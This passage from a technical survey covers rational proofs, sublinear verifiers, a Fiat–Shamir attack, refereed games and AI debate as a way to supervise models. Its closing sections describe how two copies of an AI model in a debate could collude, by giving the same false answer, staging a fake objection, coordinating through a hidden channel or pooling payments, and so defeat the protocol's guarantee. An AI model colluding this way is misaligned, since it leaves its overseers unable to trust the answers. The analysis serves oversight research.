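If the verifier could tell a knowledgeable prover from an ignorant one, it could check the premise about ability directly. Azar and Micali leave open whether this is possible, but cite two encouraging results about forecasters. Babaioff, Blumrosen, Lambert and Reingold restrict the probability distributions an expert might know, and show that a test can then identify experts whose information is valuable. Fortnow and Vohra construct an efficient test that forecasters with limited computing power cannot pass. Neither result settles the question for rational proofs, where the prover knows the answer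 to a fixed computational problem rather than the probabilities of future events.

The sum-check protocol already tests exact counts, but it takes many rounds. A constant-round test that almost no prover with a wrong count could pass would collapse the polynomial hierarchy. This obstacle does not apply to a test that only has to stop provers with limited computing power, which are the ignorant provers Azar and Micali ask about.

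## Verifiers that read only part of the input

No real prover can count the satisfying assignments of every formula with 100 variables. Most of what people pay a cloud provider to compute is far easier, such as totals over a database or the output of a program that runs for an hour. The client could often do this work itself, given time, so a protocol is only useful if checking the answer takes much less work than computing it. The protocols below even let the verifier skip most of the input. It can look up any entry by its address, and in a file of a million bits it may read only two.

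Campanelli and colleagues give two reasons for a verifier to read only part of its input. A client with a slow connection may keep its data in the cloud and be unable to download all of it for every check. Even a client that has the data at hand may need a lot of computation to process it. With Groth16, a cryptographic proof system known for its short proofs, preparing an input of about a million entries can take a thousand times as much computation as the main step of the check. In either case, the storage must return the true bits, because the protocols protect the client against a lying prover but not against corrupted data.

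### One unread bit

Suppose the verifier wants to know whether the number of 1s in an n-bit file is odd or even, which is called the file's parity, and reads q of the bits on average. If the parity is odd, an honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of this almost every time. Since the verifier reads only q of the n positions on average, there is some position that it reads with probability at most q/n. Flipping the bit there makes the parity even, but a prover that behaves as it would for the original file will still convince the verifier that the parity is odd, unless the verifier reads that bit. If the verifier reads 20 bits out of a million, the chance that it reads the flipped bit is at most 1 in 50,000.

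Ordinary soundness is therefore impossible for parity when the verifier reads so little. A proof of proximity settles for a weaker guarantee, that the input is close to one for which the claim is true. A rational proof instead pays the prover and only has to make lying less profitable on average than telling the truth, which a 1 in 50,000 chance of losing a large fee does.

The same argument limits how much a lie can cost the prover. Let p be the probability that the verifier reads the flipped position when the prover answers honestly about the original file, and let p′ be the same probability for the altered file. If the largest payment is 1, a prover that treats the altered file as the original earns at least the original's honest payment minus p. A prover that treats the original as the altered file earns at least the altered file's honest payment minus p′. The honest payments cancel when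 the losses from the two lies are added, so the reward gap is at most (p + p′)/2. This bound averages q/n over all files and positions, so it is at most q/n for at least one pair of files. A verifier that reads 20 bits out of a million must therefore offer at least 50,000 dollars to make every wrong parity cost the prover at least a dollar.

### Counting the inputs of a gate

Azar and Micali published the first protocol of this kind in 2013, and Azar describes it in detail in his thesis. The protocol applies to circuits of threshold gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least k of its inputs are 1, so it can act as an "or" (k = 1), an "and" (k equal to the number of inputs) or a majority vote. The gates form layers, each taking its inputs from the layer below, and the number of layers stays fixed however long the input is. Such circuits can multiply and divide long numbers.

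For a single gate with n inputs, the verifier pays the prover to report how many inputs are 1, as in the earlier example of a list of bits, where a wrong count costs the prover at least 2/n². The verifier then compares this count with k to find the gate's output.

With several layers, the verifier follows one random wire down:

1. The prover states how many inputs of the top gate are 1.
2. The verifier picks one of these inputs at random. It is the output of a gate in the layer below, and the prover states how many of that gate's inputs are 1.
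3. They repeat this until they reach the bottom layer, where the verifier reads one bit of the file.
4. The verifier works back up. The bit determines the payment for the lowest count. That count determines the gate's output, which in turn determines the payment for the count above it.

For example, nine people vote in three districts of three, and a candidate needs a majority in at least two districts to win the election. One candidate gets all three votes in district A but only one each in B and C. She has five of the nine votes but loses because she won only one district. As a circuit, this is three majority gates feeding into a top gate with k = 2.

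An honest prover first reports one district won. If the verifier picks district B, the prover reports one vote there, and the verifier reads one of B's three ballots. The prover could instead claim two districts and, if the verifier picks one that the candidate lost, report two votes there to match. As with the nested questions discussed earlier, the verifier must prevent this by giving the payment for the vote count more weight than the payment for the district count. A vote count that is off by one costs the prover 2/9, and whether a district counts as won changes the district payment by at most 2. Any weight below 1/9 for the district payment is therefore small enough, and the table uses 1/10.

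| Prover's strategy | Average payment for the vote count | Average payment for the district count | Total with equal weights | Total with weight 1/10 for districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.704 | 1.556 | 3.259 | 1.859 |
| Claims two districts, reports true vote counts | 1.704 | 1.333 | 3.037 | 1.837 |
| Claims two districts, adjusts vote counts to match | 1.556 | 1.778 | 3.333 | 1.733 |

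With equal weights, the consistent liar earns the most, but with the smaller weight it earns the least. With the smaller weight, every wrong result costs the prover at least about 0.022. The largest possible payment is 2.2, so the verifier needs a budget of 99 dollars to make every wrong result cost at least one dollar.

The budget grows quickly with the size of the circuit. Azar shows that it is proportional to n^(2d) for d layers of gates with up to n inputs each. This is polynomial in n for any fixed d, but with 1,000 inputs per gate, a one-dollar loss requires a budget of about a million dollars for one layer and about a trillion for two.

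The verifier, by contrast, needs only time proportional to log n for each layer, about as long as it takes to write down the address of one input. Squaring the reported probability, as Brier's rule requires, would take slightly too long. Azar's verifier instead draws a random bit y that equals 1 with the probability the prover reported. If the prover gave probability a to the bit that the verifier read and probability c to the value of y, the prover receives 2a − c + 1. On average, c equals the sum of the squared probabilities, so the expected payment is the same as under Brier's rule.

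### Following a false value

In 2015, Campanelli and Gennaro replaced the scoring rule with spot checks and a fixed fee. Their protocol handles circuits with two-input gates and a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input length. The prover states the circuit's output and the two values that enter the top gate. The verifier checks that these values produce the stated output, picks one of them at random and asks for the two values that enter the gate it came from. It repeats this check layer by layer until it reaches the bottom, where it compares the last two values with the corresponding bits of the input. It pays the fee only if every check succeeds.

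A parity circuit for the four bits 1, 0, 1, 1 shows how the verifier can catch a false answer. One gate computes the parity of the first pair, which is odd (1), another computes the parity of the second pair, which is even (0), and the top gate combines these into the correct answer, 1. A prover that claims 0 must misstate the parity of one of the pairs, for example by saying that both are odd. If the verifier picks the first pair, everything it sees is true and it pays. If it picks the second, the prover must name two bits with odd parity, at least one of which will differ from the file.

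In general, if a gate's output is false, at least one of its two inputs is false, and the verifier checks that input next with probability at least ½. In a circuit with d layers, the verifier catches a lie with probability at least 1/2^(d−1). The parity circuit for a file of 2^20 bits has 20 layers, so the chance is one in 524,288. The verifier must offer a fee of $524,288 for a lie to cost the prover $1 on average. Paying for the number of 1s by Brier's rule would require a fee of about $1 trillion.

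No other protocol that reads two bits can do better on parity, because the limit derived above, q/n, is 2/n for q = 2, and the spot checks already achieve it. Repetition does not get around the limit. To catch a lie half the time, the verifier would have to repeat the check about 363,000 times, making about 727,000 look-ups, so it could reasonably read the whole file instead.

Campanelli and colleagues point out that the prover does essentially no extra work, since it only sends values it has already computed, and that the protocol needs no cryptographic assumption. The protocol's weakness is that each additional layer of the circuit can halve the verifier's chance of catching a lie, so that chance could be only 2^−99 for a circuit with 100 layers.

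### Short messages and long ones

Azar shows that a verifier with logarithmic time, a polynomial budget, logarithmically short messages and a constant number of rounds can settle exactly the questions that threshold circuits with a constant number of layers can decide. This class is called uniform TC⁰, where "uniform" means that the wiring follows a simple rule, so the verifier can quickly work out which gates are connected. The election protocol, extended to more layers, shows that the verifier can settle all these questions. It can settle no others because a threshold circuit can simulate the prover by backward induction. Short messages and few coin tosses leave only polynomially many possibilities at each step, and threshold circuits can add up or compare that many numbers in a constant number of layers.

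With a longer message, the protocol can handle any computation in P, though the verifier still reads only a few bits of the message. The prover writes out the value of every gate in the circuit. The verifier picks a gate at random, looks up its stated value and the stated values of its inputs, and pays a fixed fee if they agree. If the final output is wrong, at least one gate must be inconsistent with its inputs or with the file. In a circuit with a million gates, a wrong output therefore lowers the prover's expected payment by at least a millionth of the fee. The number of layers no longer matters, so the protocol also works for long calculations in which each step depends on the one before.

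The prover can show whether a formula is satisfiable to a verifier that has no time to read the whole formula. Suppose the formula consists of 100 clauses that must all hold, each an "or" of three variables or their negations. The prover sends the assignment that satisfies the most clauses, together with the number it satisfies, say 99. The verifier picks a random clause, looks up its three variables in the assignment and pays a fee if the clause holds. It then checks another random clause and uses the result to pay for the stated number by Brier's rule, with a much smaller weight. The prover maximizes its expected payment by sending the best assignment and the correct number. Since 99 is less than 100, the verifier concludes that the formula is unsatisfiable.

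By combining these two protocols, Azar shows that a verifier can use one long message to solve exactly the problems that a polynomial-time machine can solve with parallel NP queries. For a polynomial-time verifier with the same budget and number of rounds, the limit is P^||MA. If MA equals NP, the two classes are the same, so reading everything does not let a verifier solve more problems than reading very little.

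As with the half-or-one rule, the reliability of the answer "unsatisfiable" depends on how well the prover can search for a satisfying assignment. For a computation in P, by contrast, the prover only has to run the program.

### Hiding the questions

Spot checks need a round of messages for each layer. If the verifier sent all its coin tosses at the start to save time, the prover would see which wire the verifier would follow and put the false values elsewhere. Guo, Hubáček, Rosen and Vald solved this problem in 2014 with cryptography, which makes the protocol a rational argument.

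Private information retrieval can reduce the spot-checking protocol to one round. This technique lets a client fetch one entry from a server's table without revealing which entry it wants. In the spot-checking protocol, the prover's reply at each layer depends only on the coin tosses so far. The million-bit parity circuit requires 19 tosses, so the prover can list its replies to every possible sequence in tables of at most 2^19 entries. The verifier tosses all its coins in advance and sends one hidden request for each layer. The prover answers all the requests at once, and the verifier checks the replies as before.

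A prover with enormous computing power could break the encryption and read the requests, and even one with limited power has a tiny chance of learning something useful. The definition of a rational argument therefore allows deviations that gain a negligible amount, meaning one that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial. But a prover that gives wrong answers with noticeable probability must lose a noticeable amount. The method only works if the original protocol has a reward gap of at least 1 divided by a polynomial, since a smaller expected loss might not outweigh what the prover could gain from weaknesses in the encryption. The spot-checking gap is large enough for circuits of logarithmic depth, but too small for much deeper ones.

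*Rational Sumchecks* (Guo, Hubacek and colleagues, 2015) extends the result to every problem in P. It starts from existing interactive proofs for long computations, in which the verifier works quickly until the final step, when it must evaluate, at a random point, a polynomial that encodes the input. The value is a sum with a term for every part of the input, so computing it requires reading the whole input. The ordinary sum-check protocol cannot be used for this step because it relies on polynomials of low degree, and the raw input may not have one.

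The rational sum-check instead pays the prover for the sum it reports. Suppose the input consists of the numbers 3, 0, 5 and 6, all below 7. The verifier picks one at random and tosses a biased coin that lands heads with probability equal to the number divided by 7. The overall chance of heads is 14/28, so a prover that reports a sum of 14 is forecasting heads with probability ½. Brier's rule pays the most on average when the forecast matches the true probability. This works for any list of numbers, whatever the degree of the polynomial that produces them.

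The proofs need the sum modulo a prime, but a remainder alone does not determine the chance of heads. The prover therefore sends both the full sum, 14, and its remainder modulo 7, which is 0. The verifier checks that the remainder matches the sum and bases the payment on the full sum.

Guo and colleagues also fit this payment into the larger proof by having the verifier pay for the final sum only if all the ordinary checks succeed. A prover with a wrong answer must either pass these checks by luck, which happens with probability at most s, or misreport the sum, which costs it at least the reward gap Δ of the rational sum-check. The reward gap of the whole protocol is therefore at least Δ(1 − s). To reduce the exchange to one round, they take an ordinary proof with several provers and have a single server answer encrypted questions for all of them. The server might still coordinate its answers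 in subtle ways, so they choose a proof that stays sound under such coordination.

The guaranteed gap is noticeable in the theoretical sense but small in practice. For the rational sum-check, it shrinks at least as fast as 1/n², where n is the input length in bits. With a million-bit input, guaranteeing that a wrong answer costs the prover one dollar would require a budget of more than a trillion dollars.

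### Towards practical use

This construction for P relies on fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on encrypted data but is slow. Campanelli and colleagues replace the encryption with parts from modern cryptographic proof systems. In these systems, the prover encodes the computation as polynomials, and the verifier asks for their values at random points. Some polynomials contain the intermediate results, which only the prover has, so the prover commits to them cryptographically and proves each value. Other polynomials describe the program and the input, which the verifier has stored. For these, the prover just states the value and supports it with a rational proof.

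In a rational proof of a polynomial's value at a point t, the verifier computes t, t², t⁴ and so on by repeated squaring. Every other power of t is a product of some of these. A circuit of logarithmic depth can then multiply each power by its coefficient and add up the results. The spot-checking protocol verifies that circuit, and the verifier looks up only a few coefficients.

The table compares the two constructions, where n is the length of the input and T is the size of the computation. All the resource requirements also grow with the desired level of cryptographic security.

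| | Guo and colleagues | Campanelli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 2 | proportional to log n |
| Communication | polynomial in log n | proportional to log n |
| Prover's time | polynomial in T | proportional to T log T |
| Verifier's time | polynomial in log n | proportional to log n |
| Verifier's coins | secret | public |
| Cryptographic assumption | very secure fully homomorphic encryption | a simpler assumption about certain algebraic groups |

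These costs are growth rates, not measured running times, although Campanelli and colleagues describe their prover as concretely efficient. The reward gap is likely to be small. For a polynomial with about a million coefficients, the circuit has roughly 26 layers, so a single spot check may catch a false value only once in about 30 million runs.

A client could instead compute a short digest of its data once and ask for an ordinary cryptographic proof that refers to the digest. Such a proof offers full soundness. Campanelli and colleagues object that the prover takes much longer to produce it, because common hash functions require a lot of computation inside a proof, and that the client must update the digest whenever the data change. The rational approach avoids these updates, which is an advantage for a database that changes every minute. For a fixed archive, a single digest may be the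 better choice.

They also show that rational proofs without cryptography cannot be this short for all problems in NP. If an NP problem had a public-coin rational proof with logarithmic communication and a noticeable reward gap, a randomised algorithm could solve the problem in polynomial time without a prover.

### A verifier that wants to pay less

All of these protocols assume that the verifier tosses fair coins and pays what it owes. A verifier that wants to save money might do neither. Suppose 5 of a gate's 8 inputs are 1 and the prover says so. Under Brier's rule, the verifier owes $1.71875 if it reads a 1 and $1.21875 if it reads a 0. It can save $0.50 by searching the inputs for a 0 and claiming that it chose this one at random.

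This also removes the prover's reason to be honest. If the prover expects the verifier to produce a 0 whenever any input is 0, it does best by reporting that none of the inputs is 1, which earns the full payment of 2. The verifier then gets a wrong answer because of its own cheating.

The spot-checking protocol is less vulnerable because an honest prover passes every check and earns the same fee whatever coins the verifier uses, though the verifier can still refuse to pay. For scoring rules, a standard remedy is for the verifier and prover to toss the coins jointly. The verifier first sends an encrypted random number, and the prover replies with its report and a random number of its own. The verifier then reveals its number, and the sum of the two determines which input it reads. Neither party can steer the choice, provided the verifier must pay the maximum if it refuses to reveal its number.

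In 2017, Inasawa and Yasunaga studied rational verifiers, which try to pay less. In *Fiat-Shamir Goes Rational*, Campanelli and Datta write that they know of no other work on such verifiers, and that this one applies only to specific threshold circuits. They see smart contracts as a more general solution. A smart contract is a program that runs on many computers in a blockchain and can hold and pay out money. Once the client puts the payment rule and the money into the contract, the client can no longer change the rule or refuse to pay.

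### Replacing the coins with a hash function

Exchanging many messages with a contract is slow, since each message takes time to reach the blockchain. Campanelli and Datta therefore ask whether the prover could send everything in one message. The standard method for ordinary proofs is the Fiat–Shamir transform. Whenever the verifier would toss coins, the prover applies a public hash function to the conversation so far and uses the result as the verifier's coins. Anyone can later recompute the hashes. For the analysis, cryptographers model the hash function as a random function.

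In a strong ordinary proof, a false claim might pass with probability 2^−100, so a prover gains nothing by trying a few billion variations. In a rational proof, the verifier usually misses a lie, and lying is unprofitable only because the verifier occasionally catches it. A prover that can compute the hashes itself can check before submitting whether its lie would be caught. In the parity circuit, it would discard a transcript that fails, move the false value to another branch and hash again.

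Campanelli and Datta prove that the transform breaks both Azar and Micali's protocol for threshold gates and Campanelli and Gennaro's spot-checking protocol. In the simplest version, the prover hashes the function, the claimed answer and the messages, but not the input, because the verifier has not read it. The attack uses the same unread bit that rules out soundness for parity:

1. The attacker takes a file of n ones and asks whether all its bits are 1. It writes an honest proof of the correct answer, "yes".
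2. The hashes determine which two bits the verifier will read. The attacker changes one of the other bits to 0.
3. The correct answer for the new file is "no". The attacker submits the old proof, which still says "yes". The hashes are the same as before, the verifier reads the same two bits, and the attacker collects the full fee.

The lie costs the prover nothing when the verifier uses the hash function, but with fresh coins the verifier would sometimes read the changed bit, and the lie would cost the prover money on average.

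Campanelli and Datta then strengthen the transform by having the verifier keep a digest of the whole file and including it in every hash, so changing one bit changes all the later choices. This stops the first attack, but another still works. Suppose the first 500 bits of a 1,000-bit file are 1 and the rest are 0. The attacker looks for a threshold gate whose output it can misreport. It tries the threshold 501 and claims the file contains exactly 501 ones, which would make the gate output 1. If the hash selects one of the first 500 positions, the verifier will read a 1 and pay about 1.502, slightly more than the 1.5 an honest prover would earn. Otherwise, the attacker tries 502, and so on. Each attempt works with probability ½, so the chance that all 500 fail is 2^−500.

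In these proofs, the attacker chooses the file or the function. A careful client might fix both, but would gain little by doing so. For a single gate with threshold 501, the attacker can try the claims 501, 502 and so on until the hash selects a 1, and each of these claims makes the gate's output wrong.

The results do not rule out every non-interactive rational proof. Campanelli and Datta expect more general impossibility theorems but leave them to future work. The one-round arguments based on encryption avoid this attack because the prover never sees the verifier's choices. However, they require a verifier that can keep a secret, and a smart contract's data are normally public. A contract could instead take its random coins from a public source that publishes new values after the prover submits its message. Spot-checking a million-bit parity circuit in this way would take 19 draws. One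 draw would be enough if the prover first committed to all the gate values with a Merkle tree and, after the draw, sent a second message revealing the values along the chosen path.

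## What a second prover changes: refereed games

A verifier that checks a long computation at random will usually miss a lie, because it seldom looks in the right place. A second prover with the same computing power can often find the lie, and will tell the verifier where to look if it gains by doing so.

Suppose two provers disagree about how many of the 8 assignments to a, b and c satisfy the formula "(a or b) and (a or c)". The honest prover says 5, which is correct, and the lying prover says 6. The verifier asks the liar to split its figure into the assignments where a is true and those where a is false. The true numbers are 4 and 1, but the liar's must add up to 6, so at least one of them is wrong. It says 4 and 2, and the honest prover disputes the 2. The liar must then split the 2 by the value of b, and split whichever of those numbers the honest prover disputes by the value of c.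 After these three splits, the provers disagree about a single assignment, which the verifier tests. If the verifier had asked the honest prover to do the splitting instead, all its numbers would have been right, and it would have passed the final test whichever ones the liar disputed.

With 100 variables, this takes 100 splits and one test, and the liar always loses. A verifier that chose the halves by tossing coins might reach the false part with probability only 2^−100.

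### The power of refereed games

This exchange is a refereed game. Kol and Raz (2014), in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, credit the model to Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz. Two provers argue for opposite answers to a yes-or-no question before a polynomial-time referee, which may talk to each of them privately. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, requires that the prover arguing for the correct answer have a strategy that, whatever its rival does, keeps the referee's probability of accepting at 2/3 or more if the answer is "yes" and at 1/3 or less if it is "no".

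When both provers see every message, games with polynomially many moves can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, the same class as with a single prover. The standard PSPACE problem, deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true, is itself such a game. One prover sets the "there is" variables, the other sets the "for every" variables, and the referee evaluates the formula at the end. For example, suppose the claim is that for every value of a, some value of b differs from it. The "no" prover chooses a, the "yes" prover replies with the opposite value for b, and "yes" wins. If b had to be chosen first, "no" would win by copying it. Shamir's single-prover protocol for the same problems needs polynomials and random points, whereas this referee only evaluates one formula.

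Private messages make the games more powerful. Feige and Kilian proved that a single round, in which the referee questions both provers at once and each replies, is enough for all of PSPACE. With polynomially many rounds, refereed games cover exactly EXP, the questions that an algorithm can decide in exponential time. *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* credits Feige and Kilian with showing that the games cover all of EXP, and Koller and Megiddo with showing that they cover nothing outside it. Apparently little is known about games with an intermediate number of rounds.

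Azar and Micali give NEXP instead of EXP when they summarise the result for polynomially many rounds. This appears to be a slip, since Kol and Raz also give EXP, as does Feigenbaum. Feigenbaum's survey does mention NEXP, but for games in which the prover arguing for "yes" cannot remember earlier rounds.

Adding a competing prover reduces the number of rounds needed to decide PSPACE problems. With one paid prover, a constant number of rounds is enough only for problems in the counting hierarchy, a class most theorists expect to be smaller than PSPACE.

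### Why the provers must be opposed

If both provers give the same false count, the referee has no dispute to settle. Kol and Raz rule this out by assuming that the prover who is right is honest and follows the protocol. *Refereed Learning* (2025), which uses two competing provers to assess machine-learning models that the learner can't inspect, also assumes that one of them is honest.

The verifier can instead assign the sides and pay the winner. One prover is then always on the true side, and it has a reason to play well even if it cares only about money. When the provers choose their own answers, both may choose false ones. In *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs*, Chen, McCauley and Singh object that a refereed game needs a prover that the verifier can trust to tell the truth, because one prover has to win.

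When provers choose their own answers, a payment rule can give them a reason to disagree. Suppose the verifier pays each prover F dollars if they agree, and otherwise pays 2F dollars to the winner of the dispute and nothing to the loser. If one prover lies, the other doubles its fee by telling the truth instead of agreeing.

The cost of computing can undermine this rule too. Suppose a correct answer costs 10 dollars to compute, while a free default answer is right 99 per cent of the time. If the rival sends the default, computing the answer earns an extra F dollars in one case in a hundred, so it pays only if F is above 1,000 dollars. The threshold is the same against an honest rival, because sending the default then loses F dollars equally often. With a smaller fee, both provers send the default and the verifier sees them agree.

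### Finding one disputed step

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum apply the idea to ordinary programs in *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013). A client gives the same program to several servers and can identify the correct result as long as at least one of them is honest. van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, in *VerSum*, describe how the client settles a disagreement between two servers. For a program that runs for 2^20 steps, about a million, the search works as follows:

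1. The client asks both servers for the program's state after 524,288 steps, halfway through the run.
2. If the two states match, the client continues with the second half of the run. If they differ, it continues with the first half.
3. It asks for the state in the middle of the remaining part and halves that part in the same way.
4. After 20 rounds, only one step is left. The servers agree on the state before it and disagree on the state after it. The client carries out this step itself and rejects the server that got it wrong.

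Suppose the dishonest server's run first goes wrong at step 700,000. The two servers' states match at step 524,288, differ at 786,432, and match at 655,360, and the search continues until only step 700,000 remains. Inventing states during the search would not help the dishonest server, because the honest server has agreed to the state before the disputed step. That state is therefore correct, and running one step from it shows which server is lying.

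A program's state can fill gigabytes of memory, so the servers send short Merkle-tree digests of it. For the last step, a server reveals only the memory cells that the step uses and the hashes that link them to the digest. According to *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022), the referee's effort grows with the logarithm of the number of steps plus the logarithm of the memory size. With 32-byte hashes and about a billion memory cells, the client would receive 1,280 bytes of digests during the search and about 960 bytes of hashes for each cell revealed. Because the servers send digests, the guarantee holds only against servers that cannot find two states with the same digest.

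The client needs the search only when the servers disagree. If they agree, it accepts the result at once, because one of them is honest by assumption (*Specular*, 2022). When messages are slow, the client can save rounds by asking for more states at a time. In *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019), one party posts a list of intermediate states and the other names the first one it disputes. Dividing the run into 32 parts each time would reduce the search from 20 rounds to four.

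The honest server doesn't need to be in the majority, because it wins every dispute. Van den Hooff and colleagues use this to let small devices outsource computations over Bitcoin's transaction log, which was 14 gigabytes in January 2014. They reason that a client would choose only operators it believes to be honest, but someone might still hack a server or coerce its operator. Using several independent servers protects the client unless all of them are compromised.

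A second prover also helps without digests. For a circuit with d layers, Kol and Raz give an r-round protocol whose communication grows with d^(1/r), apart from a smaller factor that depends on the circuit's size. In the single-prover proof they build on, both the communication and the number of rounds grow with d. If d is 10,000, using two rounds with competing provers reduces the factor that depends on d from 10,000 to 100.

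### What takes the rival's place

Campanelli and Gennaro's single-prover protocol halves a program's run in the same way, but the client picks which half to check by coin toss instead of relying on a rival prover. The client may reach the invalid step this way only about once in a million runs, whereas an honest rival would always lead the client to it.

Without a rival prover, the client must offer a much larger reward to deter lying. With one prover, the fee must be about a million dollars for a lie to cost the prover one dollar on average. In the refereed version, a liar loses its whole fee, so a one-dollar fee imposes the same loss. But the client must pay for the computation twice, even when nobody lies.

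The sum-check protocol uses algebra instead of a rival prover to catch a lie about either half of a count, and its random values nearly always expose one. It works only if the verifier can turn the computation into a polynomial, which it cannot do with a human's judgements.

### Debate between AI models

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI. Chen, Kalai and Xi give the example of a legal contract written by a language model, which would take a person too long to check passage by passage. In a debate, one model can defend the contract while the other challenges a particular passage, and the judge reads that passage.

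Irving and his co-authors showed that debate can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE if the models have unlimited computing power. But the honest debater might need that power to find its winning replies, and real models don't have it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras therefore developed doubly-efficient debate, in which the models need only polynomial time and the judge does much less work than they do. The halving protocol already has this property for ordinary programs, since an honest server only runs the program and answers questions about that run. Doubly-efficient debate extends it to tasks that rely on many human judgements, of which the judge supplies only a few.

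In the halving protocol, an honest server can find the faulty half by comparing its rival's run with its own. Debaters may have nothing similar to compare. Suppose a dishonest model claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. It splits this into two claims, that the lower half of the range of possible factors contains no factor and that the upper half contains none. The honest model can quickly establish that the number is not prime, but no known method would find the factors in a reasonable time, so it cannot say which of the two claims is false. The dishonest model may not know either. Here the judge could run a primality test, but other long arguments may have no such test.

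In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras responded to this problem with prover–estimator debate. One model breaks its claim into parts, and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true instead of finding the flaw. The first model can then challenge an estimate as too high or too low. Under certain conditions, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent. One condition, stability, is that small changes in the estimates must not change the conclusion. The argument about the prime number fits this condition poorly. If the dishonest model divides the range into 1,000 parts, one of which contains a factor, a reasonable estimate of the chance that any given part contains no factor is 99.9 per cent. The claim that the number is prime requires 100 per cent for every part, so the conclusion depends on differences of a tenth of a percentage point.

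### Provers that share a payment

The provers can also work as a team. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* studies teams that receive a single payment that depends on all their messages. The members can divide the money however they like, as long as the division doesn't depend on what happens in the exchange. They can agree on a strategy beforehand but cannot communicate with each other once the exchange begins.

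Two provers are more useful than one because they are kept apart; if each could see every message, together they would be no more powerful than a single prover. Suppose the answer depends on a table with 2^100 entries, far too many to send. A single prover could invent entries to suit the questions it has seen so far. With two provers, the verifier can ask one about several entries and the other about only one of those. The second prover does not know which other entries the first was asked about, so the two can be sure of matching answers only if both use the same fixed table.

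Even with a constant reward gap, such teams can settle every question in NEXP and also in coNEXP, where a "no" rather than a "yes" may need an exponentially long certificate. With an exponentially small gap, they can settle everything that an exponential-time machine could decide with a list of parallel NP questions. Two provers and three rounds are enough, so limiting a team to a constant number of rounds does not weaken it. In the three rounds, the provers state their answer, the verifier sends each of them a question, and they reply.

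### Provers that look after themselves

Chen, McCauley and Singh also consider provers that are neither partners nor opponents. The verifier hires Merlin to solve a problem and Megan to check his answer, and pays them separately. The payments must make it in Megan's best interest to agree with Merlin when he is right and contradict him when he is wrong. Neither has to be honest by nature, and both can be paid well for a correct answer.

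Separate payments help when later questions depend on earlier answers. In the earlier two-formula example, a prover that reported a count of 6 instead of 5 lost 0.03125 on the first formula but was led to a second formula that paid 0.5 more. If Megan answers the second question and keeps the payment for it, Merlin only loses by lying, so the verifier doesn't need to make the second payment tiny.

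With a polynomially small reward gap, separately paid provers can settle any problem that a polynomial-time machine can solve by asking NEXP questions that depend on previous answers. With the same gap, provers paid as a team can settle only the problems that such a machine can solve with all its questions fixed in advance. With a constant or an exponentially small gap, both arrangements can settle the same problems.

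The proof relies on the strong assumption that each prover chooses its best reply at every point in the exchange, including points that rational provers would never reach.

### Two copies of one model

Two copies of an AI model may count as opponents, partners or separate agents, depending on what each copy pursues. Their shared weights do not determine which. Rewarding only the winner is meant to make them opponents, and a shared reward is meant to make them a team, but training may not give them the intended aims.

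Two copies of a model satisfy debate's assumption of equal ability, but they are not independent in the way that *VerSum*'s servers are meant to be. Suppose a model answers 10 per cent of questions wrongly. Two independent models with this error rate would both be wrong on 1 per cent, and might still disagree on some of these. Two copies could give the same wrong answer on all 10 per cent, and the client in the halving protocol would accept it at once. Assigning the copies opposite sides avoids this, because one then has to argue against the answer that both would have given.

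A refereed game loses its guarantee if the provers collude. Both can give the same false answer, or one can pretend to object and then dispute a part that is correct. Under the payment rule described above, the two provers always receive 2F dollars between them, so lying together costs them nothing. If they agree to send the default answer, they also save 20 dollars in computing costs.

The guarantee for a team of provers holds whatever they agree on before the exchange, because a wrong answer reduces the team's expected total payment. Two copies that can predict each other's replies are in the same position as a team with a plan. The guarantee is at risk only if a copy can find out what the verifier is asking the other, for example through a hidden channel.

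Separately paid provers can collude by pooling their money. In the example with two formulas, Merlin and Megan together would earn 3.5 with the lie and 3.03125 without it, so the lie becomes profitable again.

The table compares the four arrangements for provers with unlimited computing power.

| Arrangement | What the verifier assumes | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| One paid prover | The prover finds and sends the best-paid reply. | The counting hierarchy in a constant number of rounds, PSPACE in polynomially many |
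| Cooperating provers | They maximise their total payment and cannot communicate during the exchange. | All of NEXP and coNEXP, and more, in three rounds |
| Separately paid provers | Each maximises its own payment, and they do not pool their money. | At least as much as cooperating provers with a similar reward gap |
| Opposed provers | The prover on the true side tries to win and does not collude. | PSPACE in one round, EXP in polynomially many |

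## Answers that depend on human judgement

The sum-check protocol cannot verify tasks whose success depends on a person's judgement of the result. In the contract example from Chen and colleagues, an expert would have to judge every passage to grade a single draft for training.

Theorists model the expert as an oracle, a source that answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. The computation is an ordinary program that sometimes queries the oracle, for example with "Is passage 412 acceptable?", and continues with the answer. An oracle can also stand for a large database or the web. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, describes the typical case as a tree of subquestions with human judgements at the leaves. Running the whole tree would take too much work, so the verifier needs a protocol that lets it skip most of the steps.

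### Protocols that work with any oracle

A protocol relativizes if it still works when the prover, the verifier and the computation can all query the same arbitrary oracle. The halving protocol for two servers relativizes because, if the disputed step is an oracle query, the client makes that query itself and sees which server lied.

The sum-check protocol does not relativize. Suppose a contract has two optional clauses, a and b, where 1 means that the contract includes the clause and 0 that it does not. An expert can say which of the four possible contracts are acceptable. At the end of the sum-check, however, the verifier needs the value of a polynomial at a point such as a = 5 and b = 3, which corresponds to no contract. Write O(a, b) for the expert's answer, with 1 for "acceptable". The polynomial's value at that point is a weighted sum of all four answers:

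8 · O(0, 0) − 12 · O(0, 1) − 10 · O(1, 0) + 15 · O(1, 1).

If the expert accepts every contract with at least one of the clauses, the sum is −7, as in the earlier example of "a or b". In that example, the verifier could compute −7 from the formula a + b − ab. Without a formula, it needs the expert's answer on every possible contract, and with 100 optional clauses there are 2^100 possible contracts.

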